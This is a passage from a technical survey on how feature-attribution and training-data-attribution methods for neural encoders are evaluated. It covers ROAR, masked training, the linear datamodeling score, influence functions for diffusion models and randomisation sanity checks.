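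Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that redundant features can delay the fall in accuracy. They suggest removing more and more features and looking for a sudden drop. This works if the ranking puts the two copies close together. In the example, however, the encoder ignores x₂, so a correct ranking puts x₂ last, and the drop may not come until every feature has been removed.

An explanation can also do well on ROAR without being faithful. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, smoothed attribution maps before running the test. The smoothing used neither the model nor the image, so it could not add information about the model. Yet a Gaussian blur improved the ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons, and replacing each score with the highest one nearby improved it in 74. ROAD, a variant designed to avoid some of ROAR's problems, gave similar results.

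They trace this to the shape of the masks. On a collection of bird photographs, they retrained networks after removing either random pixels or one random block:

| Share removed | Random pixels | Random block |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75.6% | 65.9% |
| 50% | 71.0% | 28.2% |
| 90% | 62.0% | 5.3% |

ROAR measures accuracy after retraining on masked images. A network can usually infer a missing pixel from its neighbours, but not a missing block. ROAR would therefore tend to favour RELAX's smooth maps over the speckled maps of gradient methods, regardless of which describes the encoder better.

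*Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) points out that the retrained model can also use the positions of the missing pixels as clues. For example, if a mask cuts out a bird exactly, the model can use the shape of the hole to identify the bird.

### Training on masked inputs from the start

Brocki and Chung (2023), in *Feature Perturbation Augmentation for Reliable Evaluation of Importance Estimators in Neural Networks*, change how the explained model is trained instead of replacing it. In half of the training batches, they set randomly chosen pixels to zero, varying the share up to 25% for CIFAR-10 and 30% for larger photographs. They also add zeroed squares of various sizes. This takes only one training run, and the masks don't depend on any attribution method. Accuracy fell from 93.0% to 92.7% on CIFAR-10, from 76.2% to 74.7% on ImageNet and from 83.5% to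 81.5% on Food101, a collection of food photographs.

To test the explanations, they masked pixels from the highest score to the lowest and then in the reverse order, and measured the area between the two curves of the classifier's output. A larger area is better. These are some of the results for Food101:

| Method | Ordinary training | Training with masks |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.0 | 0.0 |
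| Integrated Gradients, signed | 11.6 | 67.7 |
| Integrated Gradients, absolute values | 22.6 | 29.4 |
| SmoothGrad times input, signed | 30.3 | 69.4 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 31.2 | 31.3 |

With ordinary training, Integrated Gradients scores seem to perform worse when their signs are kept, but with masked training, the signed scores perform more than twice as well as the absolute values. Removing the pixels with the most negative scores also raised the output for the predicted class, as it should if those pixels were evidence against that class. Brocki and Chung suggest that damage from masking had hidden this effect in the ordinary model.

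That is plausible, but masked training also changes the model and its gradients. The new model may be easier to explain, and the experiment can't separate this from an improvement in the test. The method also can't validate explanations of an existing encoder, because retraining produces a different one.

All of these models learned from labels. With contrastive learning, the training itself can reduce the latent shift that masking causes. If SimCLR's random variants include masked copies, the loss pulls their representations towards those of the other variants. A small shift may then mean that the encoder has learned to compensate for missing pixels, and it may still use those pixels when they are present.

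### Encoders that learn to fill in patches

Masked autoencoders suit this approach. They divide an image into patches, hide a random 75% of them and predict the hidden pixels. The loss counts only the hidden patches (*Converge to Surprise*, 2026), and the encoder processes only the visible ones (*Asleep at the Wheel*, 2026). A tester can therefore remove a patch by leaving it out of the encoder's input, without choosing a baseline to replace it.

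But this training covers a narrow range of masks. If an image has 196 patches, the encoder always receives 49 of them during training. A latent-shift curve usually starts with the whole image, which this encoder never received in training. A better test would always give the encoder 49 patches, and compare random sets that include the top-ranked patches with random sets that don't.

The tester also has to decide which vector to measure, because the encoder outputs one for every visible patch. Many vision transformers add a "class token" that summarises the image, but *Self-Guided Masked Autoencoder* (2025) reports that masked-autoencoder training doesn't update this token, so it is little better than a random vector. The tester could average the patch vectors instead, but the average changes when a patch is removed, even if the other vectors stay the same. Comparing only the patches that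 are visible in both runs avoids this.

Removing one patch can change the vectors of distant patches. *Robust Representation Learning in Masked Autoencoders* (2026) found average attention distances of about 80 to 120 pixels in every layer of a masked autoencoder's encoder, even without masking. A patch's vector can therefore depend on much of the image.

The evidence is more direct for labelled models. *Learning to Estimate Shapley Values with Vision Transformers* (2022) reports that hiding patches removed their information much better after the model was fine-tuned with hidden patches. Architecture matters too. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) cites earlier work in which large masks reduced accuracy faster in convolutional networks, which include ResNets, than in vision transformers.

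Crabbé and van der Schaar trained a simpler encoder of this kind, a digit autoencoder that reconstructs images with a random 20% of their pixels blacked out. They used it to compare training tasks, not for the latent-shift test, but it would suit that test because its training masks use the same black baseline. However, a random 20% mask removes only about 30 of the 150 ink pixels in an average digit, whereas masking the top 20% of a ranking can remove all of them. A ranked mask can remove 30 ink pixels by covering about 4% of the image, so most of the curve can involve more ink loss than the encoder typically saw in training.

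### Filling the hole with something plausible

A generative model can replace the masked region with realistic content, so that the encoder never receives an image with holes. But the generator may put back the information that the mask removed. Picard and colleagues give the example of a classifier that recognises huskies only by the snow behind them. A correct explanation highlights the snow, but the generator fills the gap with more snow, so the output stays the same and the explanation fails the test.

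They also show two very different masks, one random and one more structured, for which a diffusion model produced images with the same content. Both explanations therefore received the same deletion score. The score depended on what the generator could restore as well as on what the classifier used.

Random pixels would be a particularly weak control here. A good generator can restore scattered pixels almost perfectly from their neighbours, so the random curve would stay near zero. Any method that highlights compact regions could beat this control, even if it highlights the wrong regions. A random block of the same size would be a fairer comparison.

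Infilling is most useful for measuring what information a region adds to the rest of the input. If the first half of a heartbeat largely determines the second, the second half adds little information, even if the encoder depends heavily on it.

### Agreement and validity

These remedies produce different answers partly because they change the input in different ways. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, make this explicit by defining faithfulness relative to a family of interventions, such as replacing words with a mask symbol. An attribution is faithful for a given model, family and tolerance ξ if it meets two conditions:

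- **Agreement:** the scores predict the observed effect of each intervention to within ξ.
- **Validity:** the model's training included the altered inputs, or explicitly prepared the model for them.

In the linear example, the Integrated Gradients scores of 8 and 5 exactly predict the effects of replacing each feature with zero, but not the average changes of 1 and 2.5 from added noise. Whether the scores satisfy agreement therefore depends on the type of perturbation.

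Agreement is also stricter than the latent-shift test, which uses only the order of the scores. Scores of 80 and 50 would give the same curve as 8 and 5, but their predictions would be ten times too large.

Madsen and colleagues argue that ordinary perturbation methods are invalid because they replace inputs with values unlike those in the model's training data. Their language model, Steerling-8B, is trained to restore masked words, so masked words are normal inputs for it. This kind of training can vary the share of masked words from none to all, which covers far more cases than a masked autoencoder's fixed 75%.

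The remedies compare as follows:

| Remedy | Agreement | Validity |
|---|---|---|
| Different baseline | Testable for that baseline | Usually not met |
| Retraining without the top features | Not tested for the original encoder | Met only by the new model |
| Training on masked inputs | Testable for the encoder trained this way | Met for masks like those in training |
| Infilling | Testable for plausible replacements | Roughly met if the results resemble training data |

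None of the remedies guarantees agreement, which depends on the scores, so a tester still has to measure it. Validity is also harder to judge than its definition suggests. A mask that removes a whole bird and one that removes scattered patches may both hide 75% of a photograph, but a masked autoencoder will rarely have trained on anything like the first. Madsen and colleagues don't specify how similar a test mask must be to the training masks, so the tester has to decide whether a mask based on the importance ranking is similar enough.

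## Testing whether the right training examples were found

Removing a training example to test its importance means training a new model, whereas masking a feature and rerunning the encoder takes a fraction of a second. Most evidence for example importance in encoders therefore comes from a faster check based on class labels.

### The label-agreement rate

Crabbé and van der Schaar used labels that their encoders had never received. For an input with label y, they took the M training examples with the highest scores and calculated

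(1/M) Σₘ δ(y, yₘ)

where yₘ is the label of the m-th example, and δ is 1 if the two labels match and 0 otherwise. If seven of the ten top-ranked images for a handwritten 9 are also 9s, the label-agreement rate is 0.7.

They drew 1,000 training examples from each dataset, scored their importance for 1,000 test inputs, and compared the rate for the M most important examples with the rate for the M least important. They used fewer examples for influence functions because that method took so much computation. For this test, they also trained a second heartbeat autoencoder on both normal and abnormal beats, since the first was trained only on normal ones.

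With every method, the most important examples shared the input's label far more often than the least important ones did. Distance-based methods usually scored higher than loss-based ones.

Chance levels differ a lot between the datasets. A random ranking would score about 10% on the ten digits but about 51% on the heartbeats, because 58% of the heartbeats are normal. A score of 60% would therefore be far above chance for digits but only slightly above it for heartbeats.

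The replications mostly agree with the original. Pariza and colleagues obtained the same pattern on all three datasets and on Tiny ImageNet. Langezaal and colleagues matched the original results on digits and heartbeats but found higher rates on CIFAR-10, perhaps because their SimCLR encoder separated the classes better.

Pariza and colleagues also trained a text autoencoder on 10,000 articles from AG News, a collection of news stories in four categories. The distance-based methods did better on short lists of top-ranked articles, but SimplEx fell behind the loss-based methods as the lists grew longer. This may be because SimplEx needs only a few articles to reproduce a representation. The rest get weights close to zero, so their order may mean little.

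Some fall in the rate for longer lists is inevitable, although Pariza and colleagues take the fall as a sign that the scores are correct. A sample of 1,000 digits contains about 100 nines, so even a perfect ranking drops below 100% once M exceeds 100, and every ranking ends at about 10% when M reaches 1,000. Tiny ImageNet has 200 classes, so a sample of 1,000 images would contain about five per class, and no ranking could do much better than 50% at M = 10.

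### Why label agreement is weak evidence of influence

A distance-based method gets a high rate whenever the encoder places inputs of the same class close together. The test therefore measures how well the encoder groups the classes, and Crabbé and van der Schaar say that it also validates their encoders. But either a poor encoder or a poor importance method could then cause a low rate.

A high rate doesn't require a trained encoder. The nearest neighbours of a handwritten 9 in raw pixels are usually 9s too, so ranking examples by pixel distance would be a much harder control to beat than picking the least important examples.

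The test can also penalise a method for being right. Kong and Chaudhuri calculated VAE-TracIn scores for 128 test digits and looked at the labels of the top and bottom 0.1% of training images:

| Size of representation | Strongest proponents with the same label | Strongest opponents with the same label |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 81.9% | 37.3% |
| 96 | 84.0% | 43.3% |
| 128 | 82.1% | 40.3% |

If these scores are correct, almost one in five of the strongest proponents shows a different digit, and each counts as an error in the label-agreement rate. The strongest opponents share the label about four times as often as expected by chance. For example, the opponents of one handwritten 2 were other 2s with a very different thickness and style.

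A ranking by signed scores puts these opponents last, which raises the rate among the "least important" examples and makes the method look worse. The last examples in a distance ranking are the furthest away, and they rarely share the label. This difference could explain part of the advantage of distance-based methods. We can't tell from the figures whether it does, because VAE-TracIn scores are only estimates of influence.

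Researchers still rely on label agreement. Zarvandi and colleagues report that the top landmark from KREPES shared the input's class 87.2% of the time on census data and 77.2% on forest-cover data, compared with 80.9% and 55.0% for nearest neighbours in the latent space. They conclude that KREPES finds what drives the representation, but these results show only that it finds examples of the same class more often than nearest neighbours do.

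They also ran a deletion test without retraining. They stored the encoder's representations in a classifier that takes a vote among the 50 nearest examples, then deleted the ten landmarks that KREPES ranked highest. For one encoder trained on the census data, the classifier's confidence fell by 0.057, compared with 0.0002 for ten random deletions. If the classifier stores all million examples, ten random deletions have only about a 0.05% chance of removing any of the 50 that vote, so almost any method that finds nearby examples would do better than random deletion. Deleting the ten nearest neighbours would be a fairer comparison. The encoder also stays the same, so the test can't determine which examples influenced its training.

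### Whether an example retrieves itself

Kong and Chaudhuri also checked whether each of 128 training images was its own strongest proponent. On MNIST, this was true for 99.2% of the images when the VAE had 64 latent coordinates and 100% when it had 128. On CIFAR-10, the figure was about 60%, but it rose to an average of 99.8% when they trained a separate VAE on each class. They suggest that the VAE trained on all of CIFAR-10 had not learned the data well enough.

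The form of the TracIn score may also contribute. At each checkpoint, an image's score for itself is the squared length of its gradient, and another image can score higher if its gradient is longer and points in a similar direction. For example, an image with the gradient (1, 0) scores 1 for itself, while an image with the gradient (3, 3) scores 3 for that same image.

Distance-based methods pass this check automatically, even with an untrained encoder, because every example is at distance zero from itself. However, a perfectly accurate influence method can fail it. For example, the earlier model that fits a single number to the values 1, 2 and 6 has a best fit of 3, so its squared error on the 2 is 1. Removing the 2 from the training data moves the fit to 3.5 and raises that error to 2.25. Removing the 1 instead moves the fit to 4 and raises the error to 4, so the strongest proponent of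 the 2 is the 1 rather than the 2 itself.

An example's self-influence is its score for itself. Kong and Chaudhuri found that images with high self-influence tended to have a large training loss and were either hard to recognise or high in contrast. Images with low self-influence had similar shapes or backgrounds.

To test whether self-influence could help clean data, they added 1,000 images from EMNIST, another collection of handwritten characters, to MNIST, and 1,000 photographs of faces to CIFAR-10. Sorting by self-influence moved the added images towards the top, with areas under the detection curve of 0.887 for MNIST and 0.760 for CIFAR-10, where 0.5 is chance. Since self-influence rises with the loss, the natural control is to sort by the loss alone. The result is also weak evidence about influence between examples, because TracIn calculates self-influence from an image's own gradients.

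### Removing examples and training again

Retraining without the example is a more direct test, but even two training runs on identical data give different models, because the initial weights and the order of the examples are random. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024) cites earlier work in which this noise often hid the effect of removing a single example.

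Suppose the random seed typically shifts the loss on an input by 0.1, while removing one training example shifts it by 0.001. Averaging over 50 independent pairs of runs still leaves a standard error of 0.1 × √2/√50 = 0.02, which is 20 times the effect of removing the example.

Testers can reduce the noise by giving both runs in a pair the same initial weights and the same order of examples. *LoRIF* (2026) does this for GPT2-small, a language model, on a training set of 1,024 text sequences. It removes 50 of the sequences one at a time and retrains with 50 seeds for each removal. Including the 50 runs on the full data, measuring the influence of 50 examples takes 2,550 training runs. *LoRIF* picks the 50 sequences at random before computing any scores, so the test covers ordinary examples as well as top-ranked ones.

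Some researchers have avoided full retraining by training the finished model a little further without the example. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* warns that this may measure the effect of the extra training rather than the effect of removing the example, especially if the model had not converged.

Removing the top-ranked 10% of examples together has a bigger effect than removing them one at a time. But this tests only the top of the ranking, and it requires retraining the model separately for each input, because each input has a different top 10%.

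### The linear datamodeling score

The linear datamodeling score (LDS), which Park and colleagues introduced in 2023, tests the whole ranking and uses the same retrained models for every input. It treats example importance as a prediction problem, an approach that *The Journey, Not the Destination* (2023) traces to earlier work on "datamodels". Good scores should predict what a model would output if it had trained on different data. The procedure is:

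1. Draw many random subsets of the training data, each containing, for example, half of the examples.
2. Train a new model on each subset, preferably several times with different seeds, and average its output on the input being explained.
3. Predict each subset's output by adding up the importance scores of the examples in it.
4. Calculate the Spearman rank correlation between the predicted and actual outputs. It is 1 if both put the subsets in the same order and about 0 if the predictions are useless.
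5. Average this correlation over many inputs.

Suppose a training set has four images with importance scores A = 5, B = 3, C = 1 and D = −2. A positive score marks a proponent, so a subset with a higher total should give a lower loss. The table shows every way to keep two images:

| Images kept | Sum of scores | Predicted rank | Loss after retraining | Actual rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 8 | 1 | 0.20 | 1 |
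| A and C | 6 | 2 | 0.30 | 3 |
| B and C | 4 | 3 | 0.35 | 4 |
| A and D | 3 | 4 | 0.28 | 2 |
| B and D | 1 | 5 | 0.50 | 6 |
| C and D | −1 | 6 | 0.45 | 5 |

The differences between the ranks are 0, 1, 1, 2, 1 and 1, and their squares sum to 8. The Spearman correlation is 1 − 6 × 8/(6 × 35) = 0.77. Papers usually report this as a percentage, here 77%.

The LDS doesn't measure whether the signs of the scores are right. All subsets have the same size, so subtracting 10 from every score lowers every sum by 20 and leaves the order unchanged. All four images would then count as opponents, but the LDS would still be 77%.

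Adding up scores also ignores redundancy, such as duplicate images, so even the best possible scores may fall short of 100%.

The LDS also depends on the size of the subsets. When each subset leaves out half of the data, the LDS measures how well the scores predict large changes. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* reports that the LDS drops sharply when each subset leaves out only one example, which suggests that noise hides the effect of removing that example.

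### What to measure when there are no labels

For a classifier, the output in step 2 can be the loss on the correct label. For an autoencoder, it can be the reconstruction error, but this also depends on the decoder, so a change in it may have little to do with the representation.

With SimCLR's loss, a tester would have to use the same reference images and random variants for every retrained encoder, because changing either would add noise to the loss.

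Measuring the representation directly is closer to what the scores are meant to explain, but a rotation of the latent space would look like an effect of the removal. For example, the earlier rotation of a heartbeat from (3, 4) to (5, 0) would count as a shift of 4.47.

One solution is to align the two latent spaces first. Let f be the original encoder, f′ the retrained one and x₁, …, xₖ a set of reference inputs. After subtracting each encoder's average representation over the reference inputs, the tester finds the rotation or reflection T that minimises

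Σᵢ ‖T f′(xᵢ) − f(xᵢ)‖²

This is the orthogonal Procrustes problem, which has an exact solution. If the matrix Σᵢ f(xᵢ) f′(xᵢ)ᵀ has the singular value decomposition UΣVᵀ, then T = UVᵀ. The effect of the removal on a new input x is ‖T f′(x) − f(x)‖, with both representations centred in the same way. The input x should not be one of the reference inputs, because the alignment was chosen to make their distances small.

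The digit autoencoder can also stretch its latent space without changing its reconstructions, and a rotation can't undo the stretching. A general linear map would, but fitting one for an encoder with 512 coordinates would take far more than 512 reference inputs. A more flexible map can also hide real differences between the encoders.

Comparing distances avoids having to align the two latent spaces. The tester measures the distance from x to each reference input in the original space and again in the retrained one, then compares the two lists. Rotating a space doesn't change these distances, but stretching it does.

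The tester needs two controls, whichever output they choose. Retraining on the full data with a new seed shows how much the output changes because of the seed alone, and retraining with random examples removed shows the effect of having less data.

With a generative model, the tester can also generate an image, retrain the model without certain examples, and generate again from the same random starting noise. Researchers have used this test most on diffusion models.

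### Results on diffusion models

A diffusion model generates images by gradually removing noise. During training, an algorithm adds random noise ε to an image, and the network ε_θ learns to predict that noise from the noisy image xₜ and the noise level t. The loss is the average of ‖ε − ε_θ(xₜ, t)‖² over many noise levels, so it needs no labels. People are interested in example importance for these models partly because artists whose work is in the training data want credit or payment.

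*Intriguing Properties of Data Attribution on Diffusion Models* (Zheng, Pang and colleagues, 2023) starts from TRAK, a method Park and colleagues designed for classifiers. TRAK is related to the influence function, but it compresses the training gradients with a random projection and replaces the Hessian with a matrix built from the compressed gradients. The obvious way to apply TRAK to a diffusion model is to use gradients of the diffusion loss.

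Zheng and colleagues discovered by chance that gradients of other functions work better. Their method, D-TRAK, uses ‖ε_θ(xₜ, t)‖², the squared length of the predicted noise. This function ignores the true noise, so it doesn't measure whether the prediction is right, and nothing in the theory of influence functions recommends it. These are the LDS results for generated images, with gradients from 100 noise levels:

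| Method | CIFAR-2 | CIFAR-10 | ArtBench-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of raw pixels | 5.4% | 2.6% | 2.7% |
| Similarity of CLIP representations | 4.0% | 1.7% | 8.7% |
| TracIn | 3.7% | 1.4% | 13.9% |
| TRAK | 15.9% | 10.3% | 20.0% |
| D-TRAK | 25.7% | 16.1% | 26.5% |

CIFAR-2 contains two of CIFAR-10's classes, and ArtBench-2 is a collection of paintings. Zheng and colleagues trained three models on each subset and averaged their outputs to reduce noise.

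The similarity methods do badly here, although similarity usually scores best on label agreement. The two results are not directly comparable, because the similarities here come from pixels and CLIP rather than from the diffusion model's own representations. Still, the results here show that finding images that look alike is a poor way to predict the effect of retraining. Using gradients does not guarantee good predictions either, since TracIn did no better than the similarity methods on the two CIFAR datasets.

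A possible explanation for D-TRAK's success starts from the gradients of the two functions:

- Diffusion loss: 2(ε_θ − ε)ᵀ∇ε_θ
- D-TRAK: 2ε_θᵀ∇ε_θ

Both gradients contain ∇ε_θ, which describes how the predicted noise responds to the weights. The first multiplies it by the prediction error, which is small in a well-trained network and may be mostly random. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the second preserves more of the information in ∇ε_θ. When they blended the two functions in different proportions, the version equivalent to TRAK performed worst. They say they have no satisfactory theoretical explanation.

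They also removed the 1,000 top-ranked training images for each of 60 generated images, retrained the model, and generated again from the same starting noise. On CIFAR-2, the median pixel distance between the old and new images was 8.97 with D-TRAK's ranking and 5.90 with TRAK's. The median CLIP similarity was 0.881 with D-TRAK and 0.943 with TRAK. D-TRAK also caused larger changes on ArtBench-2 and on CelebA, a collection of face photographs. This is good evidence because it doesn't rely on adding up scores, but a large change in the image doesn't show that the original image has become less likely.

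#### A better Hessian

Mlodozeniec, Immer and colleagues (2024), in *Influence Functions for Scalable Data Attribution in Diffusion Models*, object that D-TRAK was optimised for the LDS and has no theoretical motivation. They keep the ordinary influence formula and improve its approximation of the Hessian. TRAK's approximation depends on the prediction errors, while theirs depends only on how the network's predictions respond to its weights. Part of D-TRAK's gain may therefore have come from correcting for a poor Hessian approximation.

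Their method had a higher LDS than TRAK in every setting, and a higher LDS than D-TRAK when they used the diffusion loss as the measurement. On CIFAR-2 and CIFAR-10, removing the 2% or 10% of training images it ranked highest raised the loss on the generated images more than removing those the other methods ranked highest.

The new method is also easier to use. All of these methods add a small constant to the Hessian to make it invertible, and TRAK and D-TRAK can fail completely if the constant is too small. Finding a good value requires an LDS benchmark, which involves retraining many models, the step these methods are meant to avoid. For the new method, almost any sufficiently small constant worked.

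Mlodozeniec and colleagues report three problems that a good LDS can hide:

- **The wrong measurement can work better.** The scores for the diffusion loss predicted changes in a bound on the image's log-probability better than the scores for the bound itself. Similarly, the loss at a high noise level was often a good substitute for the loss at a lower one, and sometimes better than the correct choice.
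- **The signs are often wrong.** The scores predicted that removing many groups of images would improve the loss on a generated image, but in practice removal mostly made it worse. The LDS can't detect this because it ignores a constant added to every score.
- **There may be nothing to explain.** With enough training data, the probability of each generated image was almost the same whichever half of the data they removed. The actual outputs in the LDS then differ mainly by noise, so a low score says little about the method.

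They conclude that influence functions can identify important training images but can't yet predict the size of the effect accurately enough for uses such as copyright disputes.

#### Faster methods in 2026

Newer work has improved both accuracy and speed. *Training data attribution in diffusion models via mirrored unlearning and noise-consistent skew* (2026) uses unlearning, which alters a trained model to make it forget chosen images. It reports significantly better results than earlier methods on three datasets, in tests that remove training data.

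In *Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution*, Liu, Serrà and colleagues (2026) developed TID, a gradient-based method that matches or beats the best existing methods on CIFAR-10, ArtBench-10 and the photograph collection MS-COCO. They then trained a network, TIDE, to reproduce TID's rankings from the diffusion model's internal activations. TIDE keeps most of TID's accuracy and takes 10,000 to 100,000 times less computation per image, so it can rank the training data faster than the diffusion model generates the image.

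Like Influcoder, TIDE learns from influence estimates and needs no gradients when it explains an image. Its results suggest that a diffusion model's internal activations contain enough information to predict the effect of removing data.

### What influence functions predict

Doubts about influence functions in neural networks predate the work on diffusion models. Zheng and colleagues cite a 2021 paper by Basu and colleagues as evidence that inverting the Hessian is numerically unstable, particularly in deep models. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) describes a related analysis in which Schioppa and colleagues explain why the assumptions behind the usual reading of influence functions fail when the loss is not convex.

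According to the same paper, Bae and colleagues show that an influence function can be a poor estimate of the effect of retraining without an example but a good estimate of another quantity, the proximal response. This is roughly how the trained model would change if the example had less weight and a penalty kept the model close to its current state. The proximal response may be more relevant than retraining from scratch to someone who wants to know which examples support their existing encoder. A hospital could not use it to learn how a new heartbeat encoder would behave if trained without a patient's data.

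*MAGIC* (2025) points out that standard methods predict the average behaviour of newly trained models, rather than how one particular model would have turned out with different data. Randomness in training therefore limits how accurate these methods can be, however good they are. *MAGIC* removes this limit by fixing the initial weights and the order of the data, so that only the data can change the output.

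In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) instead try to predict the whole distribution of outputs over training runs. Suppose an autoencoder's reconstruction error on an input is 3 with every seed, but removing one training example changes it to 2 with half of the seeds and 4 with the other half. The average is still 3, so a test that averages over seeds would miss the example's influence. They also show that influence functions arise naturally in this framework without assuming that the loss is convex.

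Seeds affect the LDS as well. *dattri* (2024), which presents a software library for these methods, repeated its LDS tests with five seeds for the explained model and with five sets of subsets. The error bars were small for two image classifiers, except for methods whose LDS was close to zero.

A small error bar over many inputs can be misleading. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (2026) notes that the inputs' errors are correlated because all inputs share the same retrained models. If one retrained autoencoder happens to reconstruct every digit badly, training more models helps average out its effect, but testing on 1,000 digits instead of 100 does not.

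## Tests where the right answer is known

No one knows the correct importance scores for a trained encoder, but a tester can build cases where part of the answer is known in advance. For example, the explanation should change when the tester erases what the encoder learned, and it should mark as important any cue that the tester adds and the encoder comes to depend on.

### Replacing the weights with random numbers

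In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) computed saliency maps for trained image classifiers, replaced the learned weights with random ones and computed the maps again. In one version they randomised the layers cumulatively, starting from the output, until no learned weights remained. In another they randomised a single layer and kept the rest. If a map stays the same, it can't be showing anything the network learned.

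The plain gradient and Grad-CAM changed when the network's weights were randomized. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients, did not, and neither did its product with Grad-CAM. Integrated Gradients gave a mixed result. The outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks of the network were randomized, and the ranking by absolute score stayed similar, but the correlation between signed scores fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers changed.

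On digits, black pixels alone can produce this pattern. For example, suppose an image has 150 ink pixels and 634 black ones, and two maps give black pixels zero and ink pixels unrelated random scores. Ranked by absolute value, the maps have a Spearman correlation of about 0.985, because every ink pixel ranks above every black pixel in both. If the signs are also random, the correlation between signed scores is about zero. Comparing signed scores, and only over pixels that differ from the baseline, is therefore safer.

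An untrained network can also produce a saliency map that looks meaningful. Adebayo and colleagues analyse a network that slides one small filter over an image, applies ReLU and adds up the results. In a one-dimensional example, the untrained filter is (−1, 3, −1) and the pixels are 1, 1, 1, 1, 5, 5, 5, 5, with more 1s to the left and more 5s to the right. The filter's output is negative only at the last 1, where it is −1 + 3 − 5 = −3, so ReLU sets it to zero. The gradients of the summed output with respect to the eight pixels are 1, 1, 2, −2, 2, 1, 1, 1. They differ from 1 only near the edge, so the saliency map marks the edge even though the network is untrained.

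### The same test for an encoder

An encoder has no class output, so the tester has to rebuild the function that the scores explain. For the inner product, the steps are:

1. Compute the scores for ⟨f(x), f(x′)⟩ with the trained encoder f.
2. Replace the weights with fresh draws from the distribution that training started from. Call the result f̃.
3. Encode x again and compute the scores for ⟨f̃(x), f̃(x′)⟩, with the same attribution method and baseline.
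4. Compare the two sets of signed scores over the features that differ from the baseline.
5. Repeat with several random encoders, and compare their maps with one another too.

Keeping the old f(x) in step 3 would mix two unrelated latent spaces. With COCOA, the tester has to re-encode the corpus and foil as well.

Step 5 is needed because even an untrained encoder's inner product carries information about the input. A random linear layer with many outputs roughly preserves inner products, up to scale. If f̃ is one such layer, then ⟨f̃(x), f̃(x′)⟩ ≈ ⟨x, x′⟩, and Integrated Gradients with a black baseline gives pixel i a score of about xᵢ², so the correct explanation of this encoder looks like the digit. A trained encoder's map may also look like the digit without being wrong, so the test is whether it differs from the random maps more than they differ from each other. Real encoders have ReLU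 layers and sometimes few outputs, so the linear case is only a guide. With four outputs, as in the digit autoencoder, the random maps would vary a lot.

The same arithmetic applies to randomising only the last linear layer. If that layer is wide, the new function is roughly the inner product of the activations one layer below, so a correct explanation may hardly change.

Adebayo and colleagues also trained classifiers on shuffled labels until the classifiers had memorised more than 95% of the labels. Integrated Gradients maps for digit images changed, particularly in the signs of their values, but still showed the digit. Most encoders in this field have no labels to shuffle, though one could shuffle the captions among CLIP's training images.

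### Noise, layer order and two revised tests

Noisy explanations score better than they should in these tests. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) prove this for SSIM, a measure of image similarity that depends on the covariance between matching patches. Independent random maps have zero covariance, so they get nearly the best possible score despite containing no information.

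Suppose the maps before and after randomisation have an ordinary correlation of 0.6. Adding independent noise of equal variance to each map halves this to 0.3. The noisier method looks more sensitive to the weights, even though the noise has only made it less accurate.

Randomising layers from the output down causes another problem. If the lower layers ignore a pixel, the layers above can't respond to it, so a faithful map should give that pixel a low score before and after randomisation. In a ResNet, skip connections also carry signals around the randomised layers, so the model can stay similar, in which case its explanation should too. Binder and colleagues randomised single layers of a ResNet-34 and found that the class outputs before and after were significantly correlated.

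They also found that weight randomisation and masking tests give conflicting rankings of the methods. Guided backpropagation and several versions of relevance propagation did poorly under weight randomisation, but substantially outperformed the gradient and Integrated Gradients in a masking test that replaced regions with blurred copies. Masking has its own faults, so this disagreement doesn't show which test is right.

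In *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) proposed two revisions of MPRT. One of them, Smooth MPRT (sMPRT), averages each explanation over N noisy copies of the input before comparing the trained and randomised models. They recommend N = 50 and randomise from the input upwards. The averaging worsened the results of gradient-based methods most, as expected if noise had been helping them. The largest gap in SSIM between methods shrank only slightly, from about 0.38 to 0.34 on one network and from 0.50 to 0.46 on another.

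Efficient MPRT (eMPRT) drops the comparison of maps. It randomises the whole model at once and measures the relative rise in the explanation's entropy:

[ξ(ê) − ξ(e)] / ξ(e), where ξ = −Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ

Here e and ê are the maps before and after randomization, and pᵢ is the share of pixels with scores in the i-th histogram bin. If 90% of the pixels in the trained model's map fall in one bin and 10% in another, the entropy is 0.33. If the random model's map spreads evenly over four bins, its entropy is 1.39, a relative rise of about 3.3. A method that always outputs noise gets about zero. Wickstrøm and colleagues used this kind of measurement on REPEAT and RELAX.

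The histogram ignores where the scores are. If randomisation moved every highlight but kept the same mix of values, eMPRT would be zero even though the map had changed completely. eMPRT also assumes that a random model should have a more disordered explanation. The squared-pixel example shows that this need not be true for an encoder explained by the inner product.

The revisions changed the ranking of methods a lot. Guided backpropagation, the best-known method to fail the original test, ranked above the gradient and SmoothGrad under eMPRT. Random maps scored lower than before but still beat some real methods in some settings. Hedström and colleagues also measured how reliably each test ignores small disturbances and reacts to large ones, on a scale where 1 is perfect. One of the revised tests scored highest in all 16 combinations of model and methods, often by less than a standard deviation,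 and every score was between 0.52 and 0.74.

The scores from all ten attribution methods changed at least somewhat when the weights did, so all ten pass if the test is a plain yes or no. A program that used the weights as the seed of a random number generator would also pass, because it would give a new map for every model. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) therefore treats these checks as necessary but not sufficient. A method whose scores really don't respond to the weights is useless for explaining what an encoder learned, but a ranking of the methods that do respond means little.

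### Planting a cue

A planted cue tests whether the scores find one particular dependence. For an encoder, the design could be:

1. Add a mark to some training images, chosen so that encoding it lowers the training loss.
2. Train one encoder on the marked images and another on clean ones.
3. Add the mark to held-out images and measure how far it moves each encoder's representation, relative to the typical distance between two images.
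4. Compute the scores on the marked images, and compare the share that falls on the mark for the two encoders.

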